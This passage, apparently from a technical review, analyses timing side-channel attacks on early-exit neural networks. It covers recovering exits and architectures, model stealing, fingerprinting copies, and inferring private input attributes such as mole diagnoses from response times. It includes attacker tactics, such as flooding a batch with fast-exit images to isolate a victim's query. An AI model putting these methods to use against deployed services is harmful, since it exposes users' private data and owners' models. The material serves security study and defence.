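|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.3% ± 14.9 | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 71.7% ± 8.0 |
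| ResNet-56 | 89.7% ± 21.6 | 91.2% ± 19.7 | 82.8% ± 18.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.6% ± 40.2 | 90.1% ± 13.5 | 80.6% ± 13.4 |
| WideResNet-32 | 75.0% ± 35.6 | 96.2% ± 8.4 | 94.4% ± 11.1 |

Each figure is the mean and standard deviation over five versions of the network, with two to six exits. The wide spreads are more informative than the means because they suggest that the attack worked well on some versions and failed almost completely on others. No version can score above 100 percent, so MobileNetV2's results on CIFAR-10 are possible only if at least one version scored below 30 percent. A likely reason for the failures is that noise created or removed a cluster at the fast end, which gives every deeper exit the wrong index.

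Li and colleagues argue that real models are more likely to run in less noisy conditions than these, especially in self-driving cars and robotic surgery. But outsiders would usually struggle to time a model inside a car, and the cloud services they can reach have good reasons to share hardware. Gujarati and colleagues point out that many models get too few queries to justify a card of their own.

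Sharing a card doesn't have to make response times noisy, however. Gujarati and colleagues' serving system, Clockwork, keeps many models on one machine but runs only one inference at a time on each card, because customers want predictable response times. That predictability should also make the exits easier to tell apart.

### From simulated noise to the public internet

Li and colleagues simulated a network connection to study models that run on a remote server. They measured the response time on their own machine and added a random delay drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With enough repeats per input, exit recovery returned to its highest level. That was bound to happen, because the simulated delays were independent and came from the same distribution. The experiment confirms the formula but can't show whether delays on a real network average out as well.

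The simulated noise wasn't quite Gaussian either, because Li and colleagues used only positive delays. If the distribution is centred on zero, keeping only its positive half reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6*σ*, so the attacker needs about a third as many queries as the formula gives. If the centre is far above zero, the restriction makes almost no difference.

Akinsanya and Brennan used real connections. On their local network, which ran through a home router with three other computers attached, a round trip took 1.35 milliseconds on average under light load and ranged from 0.54 to 1.85.

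For their internet tests, Akinsanya and Brennan built two web services and hosted them on a Google Cloud server in South Carolina. Fictitious Health Company lets clinics upload photographs of skin moles and predicts whether each mole is malignant. Fictitious HR estimates a job applicant's age group from a photograph. The client was in Hoboken, New Jersey, about 700 miles and seven network hops away. Round trips averaged 13.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Akinsanya and Brennan sent each image ten times, compared with five on the local network, removed outliers and averaged the rest. They then trained an attack model to guess the diagnosis or age group from the response time and scored it overall and within each cluster.

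| Task (rate of random guessing) | Network | Clusters, local network | Clusters, internet | Accuracy in best cluster | Share of images in it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles (50%) | Branchy-AlexNet | 3 | 3 | 84.9% | 26.6% | 68.2% |
| Moles | Shallow-Deep Network | 3 | 2 | 67.0% | 46.8% | 64.6% |
| Moles | RANet | 3 | 2 | 86.5% | 23.5% | 68.8% |
| Moles | MSDNet | 2 | 2 | 83.0% | 20.5% | 63.9% |
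| Moles | SkipNet | 5 | 5 | 75.0% | 10.0% | 59.7% |
| Ages (33.3%) | Branchy-AlexNet | 3 | 4 | 71.4% | 2.6% | 35.5% |
| Ages | Shallow-Deep Network | 5 | 6 | 92.9% | 3.5% | 45.9% |
| Ages | RANet | 3 | 5 | 72.9% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| Ages | MSDNet | 2 | 2 | 73.2% | 11.6% | 43.5% |

They also tested BlockDrop and SkipNet on CIFAR-10 over the same connection. Accuracy in the best cluster was 76.1 percent for BlockDrop and 60.0 percent for SkipNet, compared with 10 percent for random guessing, but those clusters held only 5.1 and 1.5 percent of the images.

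Noise affected the number of clusters most. The number changed in seven of the eleven comparisons with the local network, usually upwards, and for BlockDrop it rose from two to six. An attacker who counted clusters over the internet to find the number of exits would often have been wrong.

Guesses about the input held up better. Accuracy in the best cluster fell in nine of the eleven cases, most sharply for BlockDrop, which had reached 98.9 percent on the local network. Overall accuracy fell in six cases and rose in five. Most of the overall accuracies for the moles are exact fractions of 432, so the test probably used about 432 images. With so few, chance alone can move a result by four or five percentage points in either direction, so small changes mean little.

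For these case studies, Akinsanya and Brennan chose only neural networks that had leaked strongly on the local network. The results therefore show that a strong timing channel can remain detectable over a fairly short and steady internet route, but they provide little evidence about weaker channels or worse connections.

### One look at the victim's query

Attackers can reduce noise by repeating their queries, as often as the service allows, and averaging the times. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018), which estimates a network's depth from its execution time, averages the times of all the attacker's queries into a single number. This works for an ordinary network because the amount of computation hardly depends on the input. In a multi-exit network, a single average would mix the times of different exits, so the attacker has to average repeats of each input separately.

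A victim usually sends an image once, so the eavesdropper gets only one noisy timing measurement. Akinsanya and Brennan describe a fake user on the attacker's network who submitted a query to each service, but they don't report accuracy separately for these single queries. Their published accuracy figures cover all the test images, each of which they sent ten times. They acknowledge that noise in the victim's own measurement would reduce accuracy further.

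The size of the loss depends on the gap between exits. If a single measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds, as in their round trips to Google Cloud, averaging ten independent measurements reduces it to 0.35 milliseconds. Ten measurements then separate exits 3 milliseconds apart almost perfectly, and a single measurement still picks the right one of two neighbours about 91 percent of the time. With a 1-millisecond gap, accuracy falls from about 92 percent with ten measurements to 68 percent with one. For the VGG-16 on Tian and colleagues' graphics card, whose closest exits are 0.28 milliseconds apart, one measurement over this connection would be right about 55 percent of the time. A client who could repeat the query would need about 170 repeats to reduce the error to 5 percent.

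If an eavesdropper builds a timing profile only from averages, its clusters will be narrower than the scatter of single measurements. An attack model trained on that profile will be too confident about which exit the victim's input took. Recording single response times in the profile avoids this, but the eavesdropper's one measurement of the victim will be just as noisy.

This is less of a problem for Kannan and colleagues' eavesdropper, who can combine successive sensor readings, or for a cloud operator timing queries at the server. When Tian and colleagues' cloud operator inferred exits from measured times instead of using the true exits, the attack's success changed by at most about 1.6 percentage points on any measure.

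### What batching does to the signal

Many servers group queries into batches because a graphics card can process several inputs together more efficiently than one after another, whereas these attacks assume that the server handles queries one at a time. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) states that servers rarely process requests in isolation.

In the simplest kind of batching, the server returns all the answers when the last query in the batch has finished, so the response time reveals the deepest exit in the batch. With Branchy-AlexNet on CIFAR-10, about 66 percent of images stopped at exit 0 and 9 percent at exit 2, the end of the network. A batch of eight random images has a 54 percent chance of including at least one that reaches exit 2 and delays the rest. A slow answer therefore raises the probability that the victim's own image stopped at exit 2 only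 from 9 to 17 percent. A fast answer still proves that the victim's image stopped at exit 0, but all eight images do so in only about 3 percent of batches.

Repeating a query helps less here too, because the other images in the batch change each time. An input that stops at exit 1 takes longer than one that stops at exit 0 only if the other seven images all stop at exit 0, which happens about 5 percent of the time. The average time gap between the two exits shrinks to a twentieth of its size, so even with no extra noise, separating them takes more than 350 times as many queries. Exits 1 and 2 remain easier to separate because their average gap only halves, which raises the number of queries about fourfold.

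More advanced servers don't make finished queries wait. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a scheme that fills a place in the batch as soon as an input leaves it. *Fluid Batching* (2022) describes a similar scheme for multi-exit networks on small devices. When some inputs leave at an exit, the scheduler can pause the others, run a new group of inputs up to the same point, and merge the two groups before continuing. An input that stops early avoids later pauses, so depth should still affect latency. But the length of each pause depends on how many new inputs are waiting and how many have just left, so other people's queries add noise to the latency.

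Batching can even change the depth at which an input exits the model. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* argues that a server should never force a token, the small piece of text a language model processes at each step, to exit against the decision made at its exit point. Without that rule, the same input could stop at different depths depending on what else was in the batch.

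Batching doesn't reliably protect the victim if attackers can influence which queries share the victim's batch. An attacker could find images that always stop at exit 0 and then send many of them when the victim's query is due. If these images fill the rest of the batch, only the victim's image can delay the batch, and the response time reveals that image's exit almost as clearly as if the server had processed it alone.

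## What latency reveals about the model's structure

Response times can help determine how many layers a fixed-depth network has, how many exits an adaptive network has and where they sit, and whether a suspect model is a copy of a known one. Attackers want to know about layers and exits because a good design is expensive to develop and because knowing the design makes other attacks easier. Owners can use timing to help find copies of their own models.

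### Estimating depth from one total time

An attacker who times a network without early exits learns only one number, its average response time, no matter how many queries they send. The layers run one after another, so deeper networks tend to take longer. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu and colleagues use this to estimate a network's depth. The attacker builds many networks of known depth, times them on the same kind of processor as the target's, and trains a regression model to predict depth from response time.

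Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks on an Intel Xeon Gold 5115 server processor, averaging 20 runs for each measurement. The best of their five regressors for predicting depth was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean squared error was 3.77, so its estimates were typically off by about 1.9 layers. Its R² of 0.865 implies that always guessing the average depth would typically have given an error of 5.3 layers.

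They then attacked three VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10. The depths in the table include pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutional layers.

| True depth | Time (s) | Random forest estimate | Boosted trees estimate | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| 11 | 0.107 | 10.15 | 10.02 | 89.3% | 85.7% |
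| 13 | 0.186 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 90.2% | 85.3% |

The paper counts all six depth estimates as correct, but only because it rounds each one up. Rounding to the nearest whole number would make two of three correct for the random forest and one of three for the boosted trees.

The attacker builds a substitute for the target by using reinforcement learning to search through designs of the estimated depth. A controller network proposes a design by choosing the filter size (3×3 or 5×5) and the number of filters (32, 64 or 128) for each layer. The attacker trains the proposed network for 20 passes through the data to imitate the target's predictions, then uses its accuracy as a reward to guide the controller's next proposal. After 50 proposals, the attacker keeps the best one. All three substitutes came within 5 percentage points of their target's accuracy.

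The substitutes behave like the targets but don't reproduce their designs. The substitute for the 9-layer network has 535,114 weights, compared with 309,290 in the original. The two deeper targets contain layers with 256 filters, which the search did not allow, so the search could not have found either design.

It is also unclear how much the timing helped. With six options per layer, knowing the depth still leaves about 1.7 million possible designs for 9 layers and 2.2 billion for 13, and the search tried 50 of them. Duddu and colleagues don't report a search at the wrong depth, which would show whether the right depth makes a difference.

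Another problem is that the paper measured processor time, while a remote client can only measure elapsed time. The Python function it used adds together the time of all the program's threads and leaves out interruptions by other programs. If a server splits a wide layer across many cores, the layer may use a lot of processor time but add little to the latency. The paper suggests that a remote attacker could estimate the network delay and subtract it, but does not test this.

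### Depth and width are hard to separate

A network can be slow because it has many layers or because its layers are wide. The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is

output height × output width × filter height × filter width × input channels × output channels,

where a channel is the output of one filter. Doubling the number of channels throughout a network therefore roughly quadruples the work in each layer.

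Duddu and colleagues found that three versions of the 16-layer VGG took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds and three versions of the 19-layer VGG took between 0.55 and 1.11, so a network that takes 0.7 seconds could have either depth. Latency also depends on image size. The same VGG architecture took 0.44 seconds on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and 0.64 on the slightly larger colour images of CIFAR-10, so the attacker needs a separate regressor for each image format.

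The same problem affects large language models. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, send a model long prompts and measure how long it takes to return the first token. They describe the time as

*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*.

*L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the length of the prompt in tokens, and *d* is the hidden dimension, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The attacker fits the constants *α* and *β* on open models whose structure is public. Because *L* and *d* appear only as a product, a model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096 should take as long as one with 64 layers and a dimension of 2,048.

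Ellis and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating *d* from a different signal, the probabilities that the service reports for the tokens it generates. In principle, timing alone could separate *L* from *d*. Other operations in each layer take time proportional to *Lℓd*², so an attacker who measured both terms at several prompt lengths could divide one by the other to obtain *d*. Ellis and colleagues keep a single term because differences in hardware and serving software would distort a more detailed fit.

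The paper tests the attack on open models with 16 to 48 layers. Its depth estimates were off by about 53 percent on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters, and often by over 100 percent for smaller models. Someone who knew only the range of depths could do better by always guessing 24 layers, which would never be off by more than 50 percent. The paper also gives an average depth error of about 25 percent for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, which would be more useful, but it does not explain why the two figures differ.

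### What the gaps between exits measure

A multi-exit network gives the attacker more to work with. Once KDE has sorted the response times into clusters, the attacker has an average time for every exit and can subtract neighbouring ones. The gap between exit *k* − 1 and exit *k* is

*b*ₖ + *c*ₖ,

the time for the backbone layers between the two exits plus the time for exit *k*'s own classifier. A constant network delay leaves the gaps unchanged but is part of exit 0's average time. An outside client who doesn't know the delay can therefore measure the distances between exits but not how far into the network the first one lies.

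These distances are in milliseconds, and an attacker needs to know the hardware to convert them into layers. In the six-exit VGG-16 that Tian and colleagues timed, exit 3 returns a result after 68 percent of the full running time on a graphics card but after 52 percent inside SGX. An attacker who used the share of running time as a measure of depth in the network would place the same exit at a different depth on each platform.

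If the attacker knows the backbone and has the same hardware, they can run the backbone alone, record the time after each layer, and look for the layers whose times best match the clusters. If the backbone is unknown, the attacker has nothing to compare the gaps with.

*A Model Stealing Attack Against Multi-Exit Networks* (Li, Lv et al., 2023) describes an attack that builds a copy of a multi-exit network. Clustering response times with kernel density estimation (KDE) assigned at least 99.8 percent of queries to the right exit in every test, but it could not show where in the network the exits were. The attacker therefore chooses a backbone and places the same number of exits at even intervals along it. The attacker then trains the copy to match the target's answers and to become confident at the same exit as the target on each query.

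With a VGG backbone on CIFAR-10, the copy was 88.3 percent accurate, compared with 91.8 percent for the target, and needed 4 percent more computation. Copies made by three methods that ignore exit times needed 41 to 56 percent more. When the copy's backbone differed from the target's, for example a VGG imitating a ResNet, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. An attacker can therefore get most of a model's accuracy and speed without learning its structure, so a successful copy is not evidence that the attack recovered the original design.

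### Two designs with the same response times

A small example shows why more accurate timing would not solve the problem. Suppose two networks each have three exits and consist entirely of 3×3 convolutional layers that work on 32×32 images. Network A has 64 channels throughout and Network B has 32. Ignore the exit classifiers and the small layer that reads in the pixels. By the formula above, each layer of A needs about 37.7 million multiplications and each layer of B needs a quarter as many. If the hardware takes 0.4 milliseconds for one of A's layers and 0.1 for one of B's, the two networks could look like this:

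| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before exit 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Layers from exit 0 to exit 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Layers from exit 1 to exit 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Total layers | 6 | 24 |
| Weights | 221,184 | 221,184 |
| Time at exit 0 (ms) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Time at exit 1 (ms) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Time at exit 2 (ms) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The exits have identical response times, although one network is four times as deep as the other. An attacker could not distinguish them even by repeating every query a million times, and knowing the number of weights would not help.

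Real hardware also needs some time to start each layer, which would slow B down more than A. If starting each layer took 0.02 milliseconds, A would finish in 2.52 milliseconds and B in 2.88. A version of B with 21 layers would take as long as A. The startup time therefore changes which designs have the same latency, but it doesn't give every design a different latency.

Additional exits rule out some candidates. If the 21-layer version has 4, 7 and 10 layers in its three sections, its first two exits return results 0.06 milliseconds later than A's. An attacker who could measure that difference could tell the two designs apart, even though their total times are equal. But each exit adds only one measurement, while each section has several unknowns, including the number of layers, their width and the size of their filters.

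Timing works better as a check on candidate architectures that the attacker has found in some other way. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on image networks in which the attacker first watches which memory addresses the hardware reads and writes. Each layer writes its output to memory, and the next layer immediately reads it back, which reveals where one layer ends and another begins. The sizes of the memory blocks limit the possible dimensions of each layer. The attacker then uses each layer's running time to discard configurations that would need too much or too little arithmetic.

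### A separate latency for every instruction

Timing can reveal a complete architecture if the attacker measures each processor instruction instead of the whole inference. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong et al., NDSS 2026) demonstrates this on networks running inside Intel SGX. The attacker controls the machine's operating system, as a dishonest cloud company would, and uses a tool called SGX-Step to interrupt the protected program after nearly every instruction, recording how long each one took. For models built with Darknet, a deep learning library, this produces about 4 million latencies on average.

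An attacker can learn very little from a single latency, because many instructions take about the same time. The attack therefore uses the order of the latencies. The attacker trains a neural network beforehand to process the latencies in segments of 500 and identify the library function each instruction belongs to. A convolutional layer calls a different series of functions from a pooling or fully connected layer, and one particular function always runs between layers, so the attacker can work out the number and type of layers from the sequence of functions.

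To find the size of each layer, a statistical model divides each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a branch, and counts how often each block repeats. In a fully connected layer, for example, the library loops over the outputs and adds a constant to each. If the block in that loop runs 10 times, the layer has 10 outputs. Similar loops reveal the number and size of a convolutional layer's filters.

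Park and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly generated networks for each of three libraries. On average it recovered 97.3 percent of a network's architectural details with Darknet, 96.4 percent with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6 percent with ONNX Runtime. It got the number of layers right in every case. With Darknet, it identified the number of filters correctly 96 percent of the time and their size 98 percent of the time. It did worst on pooling layers, where it recovered the window size only 71 percent of the time, probably because just one function reveals that size. The attack would easily distinguish Network A from Network B, since it counts the layers and filters directly.

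Knowing the architecture also made a further attack more effective. The researchers built a network with the recovered design of LeNet, a small image classifier, and used it to create slightly altered images meant to cause mistakes. These images succeeded against the real LeNet 57.8 percent of the time, compared with at most 34 percent for images made with other architectures.

The attack needs far more access than a client who sends queries over the internet has. The attacker must control the operating system, run the victim's model repeatedly, know which library and version it uses, and analyse parts of the library's compiled code by hand. The researchers recorded training data from 300 models of their own and averaged 50 traces for each victim. They also reserved a processor core for the victim and fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise. The attack is a serious threat to a company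 that runs a secret model on someone else's server, but it does not show that ordinary response times reveal a model's architecture.

### Recognising a copied model

A model's owner has an easier task than a thief, because the owner doesn't have to work out an unknown architecture to recognise a copy, only check whether the suspect model behaves like the original on chosen inputs. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprinting Multi-Exit Deep Neural Network Models via Inference Time*, create images that are slow to process because they pass every early exit of the owner's model and stop only at the last one. A copy should also be slow on these images, while an independently trained model should let many of them out early.

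Earlier fingerprinting methods checked whether a suspect model gave particular wrong answers to altered images. A thief can defeat these methods with adversarial training, which trains the model to resist such images. Lowering the confidence threshold can also change the answers. Dong and colleagues' method uses only the response times.

To make a fingerprint image, the owner starts with an ordinary image and alters it slightly. Let *D*ₖ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between exit *k*'s class probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally likely. It is zero when the exit has no preference among the classes and grows as the exit becomes more confident. For a network with *n* exits, the owner changes the pixels to minimise

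*D*₀ + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₙ₋₂ − *D*ₙ₋₁.

This lowers the confidence of every early exit and raises the confidence of the last one. Another term keeps the altered image close to the original, and people usually would not notice the difference.

The owner then sends 100 fingerprint images to the suspect model and averages ten response times for each. Dong and colleagues summarise the results with an adapted version of the early-exit capacity curve, which other researchers had used to measure slowdown attacks such as DeepSloth. They divide each response time by the longest time the model takes on ordinary images. The curve shows the share of fingerprint images that the model answers within each fraction of that longest time, from 0 to 1.

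The area under this curve equals 1 minus the average time, with each time expressed as a fraction of the longest. If four images take 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 1 times the longest time, their average is 0.75 and the area is 0.25. If every image runs through the whole network, the area is 0. The test flags the suspect model as a copy when the area falls below a chosen threshold.

Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they trained 100 independent models with the same design and training data as the owner's but different initial weights. The test is demanding because a competitor's model would normally differ much more. They also modified 100 copies of the owner's model as a thief might, by compressing them, removing some of their weights, or training them further, including adversarial training. The table shows the results with the confidence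 threshold set so that early exits reduced accuracy by about 5 percent.

| Network | Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Copies flagged | 60% | 93% | 98% |
| ResNet-56 | Independent models flagged | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | Copies flagged | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| VGG-16 | Independent models flagged | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| MobileNet | Copies flagged | 98% | 100% | 94% |
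| MobileNet | Independent models flagged | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The test failed for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 because the confidence threshold was so high that hardly any images exited early. Even ordinary images had an area of only 0.03, so fingerprint images could not stand out. Lowering the threshold, which allowed a 15 percent loss of accuracy, raised the area for ordinary images to 0.55. The test then flagged 82 percent of the copies and none of the independent models.

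These percentages may be somewhat optimistic, because Dong and colleagues used a different area threshold for each network, dataset and confidence setting, ranging from 0.006 to 0.644. They do not say whether they tested the thresholds on models other than those used to choose them. The chance that a random copy has a smaller area than a random independent model doesn't depend on the threshold. It was at least 99 percent in 16 of the 18 settings, and both exceptions were ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The equivalent chance for an earlier method based on the models' answers ranged from 64 to 98 percent.

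An owner who wants to accuse someone of theft would need stronger evidence that false alarms are rare. Even when the test flagged none of the 100 independent models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 percent. The test also assumes that the thief has the original weights and cannot afford to train a new model. A copy trained on a target's answers, like those made by Li, Lv and colleagues, has its own weights, so a test using the fingerprint images would probably classify it as independent.

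The researchers timed their models on a single graphics card. Measurements over a network would need some care because the test depends heavily on the longest time for ordinary images. If the true maximum is 2 milliseconds but a delay on one image raises the measured maximum to 2.5, a perfect copy would have an area of 0.2 instead of 0. That is just below the VGG-16 threshold for CIFAR-10 but well above all three ResNet-56 thresholds at the same confidence setting, so the owner would miss the ResNet copies.

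A constant delay causes the opposite error. In the VGG-16 that Tian and colleagues timed on a graphics card, exit 0 answers after 0.41 milliseconds and the last exit after 1.96. Adding a network round trip of 13.1 milliseconds to both, as on Akinsanya and Brennan's connection to Google Cloud, would make the fastest answer take 90 percent as long as the slowest. The area could then never exceed about 0.1, and with the VGG-16 threshold for CIFAR-10 the test would flag even an innocent model that answered every fingerprint image at exit 0. The owner can avoid this by measuring the round trip separately and subtracting it from every response time before drawing the curve.

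## What latency reveals about the input

An eavesdropper who works out where a query stopped learns how soon the network became confident. This helps the eavesdropper guess an attribute of the input, such as the diagnosis of a skin mole, if inputs with different values of that attribute tend to stop at different depths.

### What "difficulty" means here

In a multi-exit network, an input's difficulty is the depth at which that network's confidence reaches its threshold, which may not match what people find difficult. Benign moles were over-represented among the fastest answers of all four early-exit and cascade networks that Akinsanya and Brennan tested, although most people without medical training can't tell benign moles from malignant ones in photographs. A network can also get an easy input wrong, because it stops when it is confident, whether or not it is correct.

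Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured something similar in ordinary networks. At several layers, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to those of a given image, and used these neighbours to classify it. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this classification always matches the network's final answer. For example, if the neighbours after layers 1 to 5 give frog, cat, dog, cat and cat, and the network's final answer is cat, the prediction depth is 4. The match at layer 2 doesn't count because the classification changed at layer 3.

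Prediction depth roughly agrees with human judgements of difficulty. Images with the smallest depth were typical examples of their class, while those with the greatest depth were confusing or had the wrong label. Average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the order in which most people would rank the tasks from easiest to hardest.

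Networks only partly agree on which inputs are easy. Baldock and colleagues found that depths in ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, matched each other more closely than depths in VGG16 matched those in a fully connected network. An attacker who wants to know which inputs are easy for a service can therefore learn something from another model, but will do better by timing the service itself.

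### Why some classes leave earlier

The exit reveals information about the class because some classes become recognisable at shallower layers than others. Kannan and colleagues give the example of a speech network with two exits, which stopped at the early exit for 61.61 percent of its "on" predictions and 33.44 percent of its "off" predictions. Both words had to pass the same confidence threshold, and "on" passed it more often because the network's average confidence was 0.83 for "on" and 0.76 for "off".

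If the two words are equally common, an observer who guesses "on" after an early exit and "off" otherwise will be right 64 percent of the time. Nobody trained the network to behave this way, but Kannan and colleagues found such differences in all ten tasks they studied.

In Akinsanya and Brennan's tests on faces, people aged 0–19 and over 50 were easier for four networks to classify than those aged 20–49, possibly because the middle group borders both of the others and can be confused with either. On CIFAR-10, however, the easy classes differed between the two layer-skipping networks, BlockDrop and SkipNet, so an eavesdropper can't assume that the order of difficulty for one network will hold for another.

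### Guessing attributes from a single number

Akinsanya and Brennan tested their six adaptive networks on the mole images, the face images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, the attacker tries to guess which of 20 broader groups an image belongs to, such as flowers or large carnivores. They could not train BlockDrop on the mole or face images because of a software problem.

The attacker uses a timing profile to train a small neural network that guesses the attribute from a response time alone. The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, and trains in minutes. In early trials it was more accurate than logistic regression or decision trees.

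The study reports the attack success rate both overall and for each cluster of response times, because an attacker may learn little about most users but a lot about those whose answers arrive unusually fast. The table shows results on the local network, in percentages. Each cell gives the overall rate, then the rate in the best cluster, with that cluster's share of the images in brackets.

| Network | Moles (guessing: 50) | Ages (guessing: 33.3) | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10) | CIFAR-100 groups (guessing: 5) |
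|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet | 70.4; 82.6 (27.3) | 45.7; 78.3 (4.2) | 16.1; 22.2 (28.8) | 6.0; 16.7 (0.8) |
| Shallow-Deep Network | 63.9; 66.7 (2.8) | 43.2; 94.3 (5.4) | 14.4; 21.7 (2.8) | 6.7; 9.6 (20.4) |
| RANet | 72.3; 95.0 (23.4) | 44.0; 81.4 (12.8) | 12.1; 25.0 (2.2) | 7.1; 10.3 (2.8) |
| MSDNet | 68.1; 89.3 (20.8) | 41.5; 77.4 (10.9) | 13.6; 20.5 (8.3) | 7.3; 9.3 (20.0) |
| SkipNet | 54.6; 77.1 (10.3) | 39.8; 48.6 (11.2) | 17.6; 61.0 (1.7) | 7.1; 8.4 (30.9) |
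| BlockDrop | – | – | 25.9; 98.9 (4.8) | 5.1; 100 (0.04) |

For Branchy-AlexNet, timing raised the attack's success rate on moles from 50 to 70.37 percent overall. In the fastest cluster, which held 27.33 percent of the images, the rate was 82.61 percent. The same attack did no better than guessing on the ordinary control networks, so the leak seems to come from the adaptive design.

The study's headline figure, a success rate 9.89 times that of guessing, comes from BlockDrop's best cluster, where the attack succeeded 98.94 percent of the time. Over all CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was about 2.6 times that of guessing. The best cluster contains 480 images, and the test set has 1,000 images of each class. If the attack network guessed one class throughout the cluster, it correctly identified nearly half of that class's images from timing.

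Attacks were much weaker on the two CIFAR datasets, partly because these have more classes than the response times can distinguish. If *L* classes are equally common and response times form only *k* distinguishable groups, the attacker can do no better than guess one class for each group. Those guesses can be right for at most *k* classes, so the success rate can't exceed *k*/*L*. With three timing groups, the limit is 100 percent for two diagnoses or three age groups, 30 percent for CIFAR-10, and 15 percent for the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100.

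BlockDrop's response times form only two clusters on CIFAR-10. Knowing only the cluster would limit the attack's success rate to 20 percent, but it reached 25.9 percent. The attack network receives the exact response time, so it must have found useful differences within a cluster. This is plausible because BlockDrop can process an input through hundreds of different routes.

Akinsanya and Brennan also tried to detect adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They expected these images to need more blocks and therefore more time. Timing identified them 62.7 percent of the time with BlockDrop and 56.5 percent with SkipNet, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

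All these attributes are closely related to the network's task. The face dataset also has labels for race and gender, but the study tested only age, which the networks had learned to predict. In an unaltered network, an attribute unrelated to the task leaks only if it affects the network's confidence. Akinsanya and Brennan's conference slides list deliberately created timing channels as future work. Tian and colleagues have since trained networks to leak attributes chosen by the attacker.

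### What one response time says about a mole

Bayes' rule shows how much a fast answer should change an attacker's opinion. In terms of odds, it is

odds of benign after timing = odds of benign before × *P*(fast | benign) / *P*(fast | malignant).

The test images were split equally between the two diagnoses, so the odds of "benign" were 1 to 1 before timing was considered. If 82.61 percent of the images in Branchy-AlexNet's fast cluster were benign, a fast answer raises those odds to 82.61 to 17.39, multiplying them by about 4.75.

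Akinsanya and Brennan don't say which diagnosis the attack network guessed in the two slower clusters, but there is a clue in the three success rates, which are exactly what 114 correct guesses out of 138, 98 out of 142 and 92 out of 152 would give. If the guess was "malignant" in both slower clusters, 218 of the 432 moles in the test were benign, which is almost exactly half, as it should be. Any other combination of guesses would put the total further from half.

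| Cluster | Share of images | Success rate | Likely guess | Effect on odds of benign | Bits revealed | Chance of malignant, if 5% before timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 27.3% | 82.6% | Benign | × 4.75 | 0.33 | 1.1% |
| Middle | 35.7% | 69.0% | Malignant | ÷ 2.23 | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| Slow | 37.0% | 60.5% | Malignant | ÷ 1.53 | 0.03 | 7.5% |

The column of bits measures how much uncertainty the response time removes. Before timing, two equally likely diagnoses leave one bit of uncertainty. If the attacker is right with probability *p* after timing, the amount removed is

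1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Weighting the three values by the clusters' shares gives an average leak of about 0.14 bit per query, roughly a seventh of the information the attacker would need to be certain of the diagnosis. This estimate treats each cluster's success rate as the probability of the guessed diagnosis. If the attack network made different guesses within a cluster, the exact times leak more than this average.

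In most clinics far fewer than half of the moles would be malignant, so the last column of the table assumes 5 percent. At that rate, "benign" is by far the better guess even after a response in the middle cluster. An attacker who always makes the likelier guess would say "benign" every time and be right 95 percent of the time, with or without timing.

The success rate would then show no leak, even though the attacker's estimate of the patient's chance of having a malignant mole would have doubled. An insurer that charged more for higher risks could still use that information. The average leak would be about 0.03 bit.

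### How far to trust the best cluster

Akinsanya and Brennan highlight the best cluster in each network, which makes the attack look stronger than it is because they chose that cluster after seeing the results. When a network has several clusters, one may score well by luck, especially a small one. A fairer test would be to select the best cluster on one set of images and measure its success rate on another, but they don't report such a test.

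The attack's 100 percent success rate against BlockDrop on CIFAR-100 comes from a cluster that holds 0.04 percent of the test set, or about four images. The attack network trained on most of the images, and the reported percentages suggest that only about 18 percent were left for testing, so the perfect score could come from a single image. Over the whole test, the attack succeeded 5.06 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing, so timing revealed essentially nothing.

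The Shallow-Deep Network's best mole cluster probably contained about 12 test images, of which the attack got 8 right. Coin tosses would get at least 8 right 19 percent of the time. The attack had some success on this network, getting 63.9 percent right overall, but there is no good evidence that this cluster leaked more than the others.

Luck can't explain the largest results. The Shallow-Deep Network's 94.29 percent on faces is consistent with 33 correct guesses out of 35, so the true rate is probably between 81 and 98 percent. BlockDrop's 98.94 percent on CIFAR-10 is consistent with 93 out of 94. For Branchy-AlexNet's fast cluster on moles, 114 out of 138 suggests a true rate between about 75 and 88 percent, so a fast answer multiplies the odds by roughly 3 to 7.

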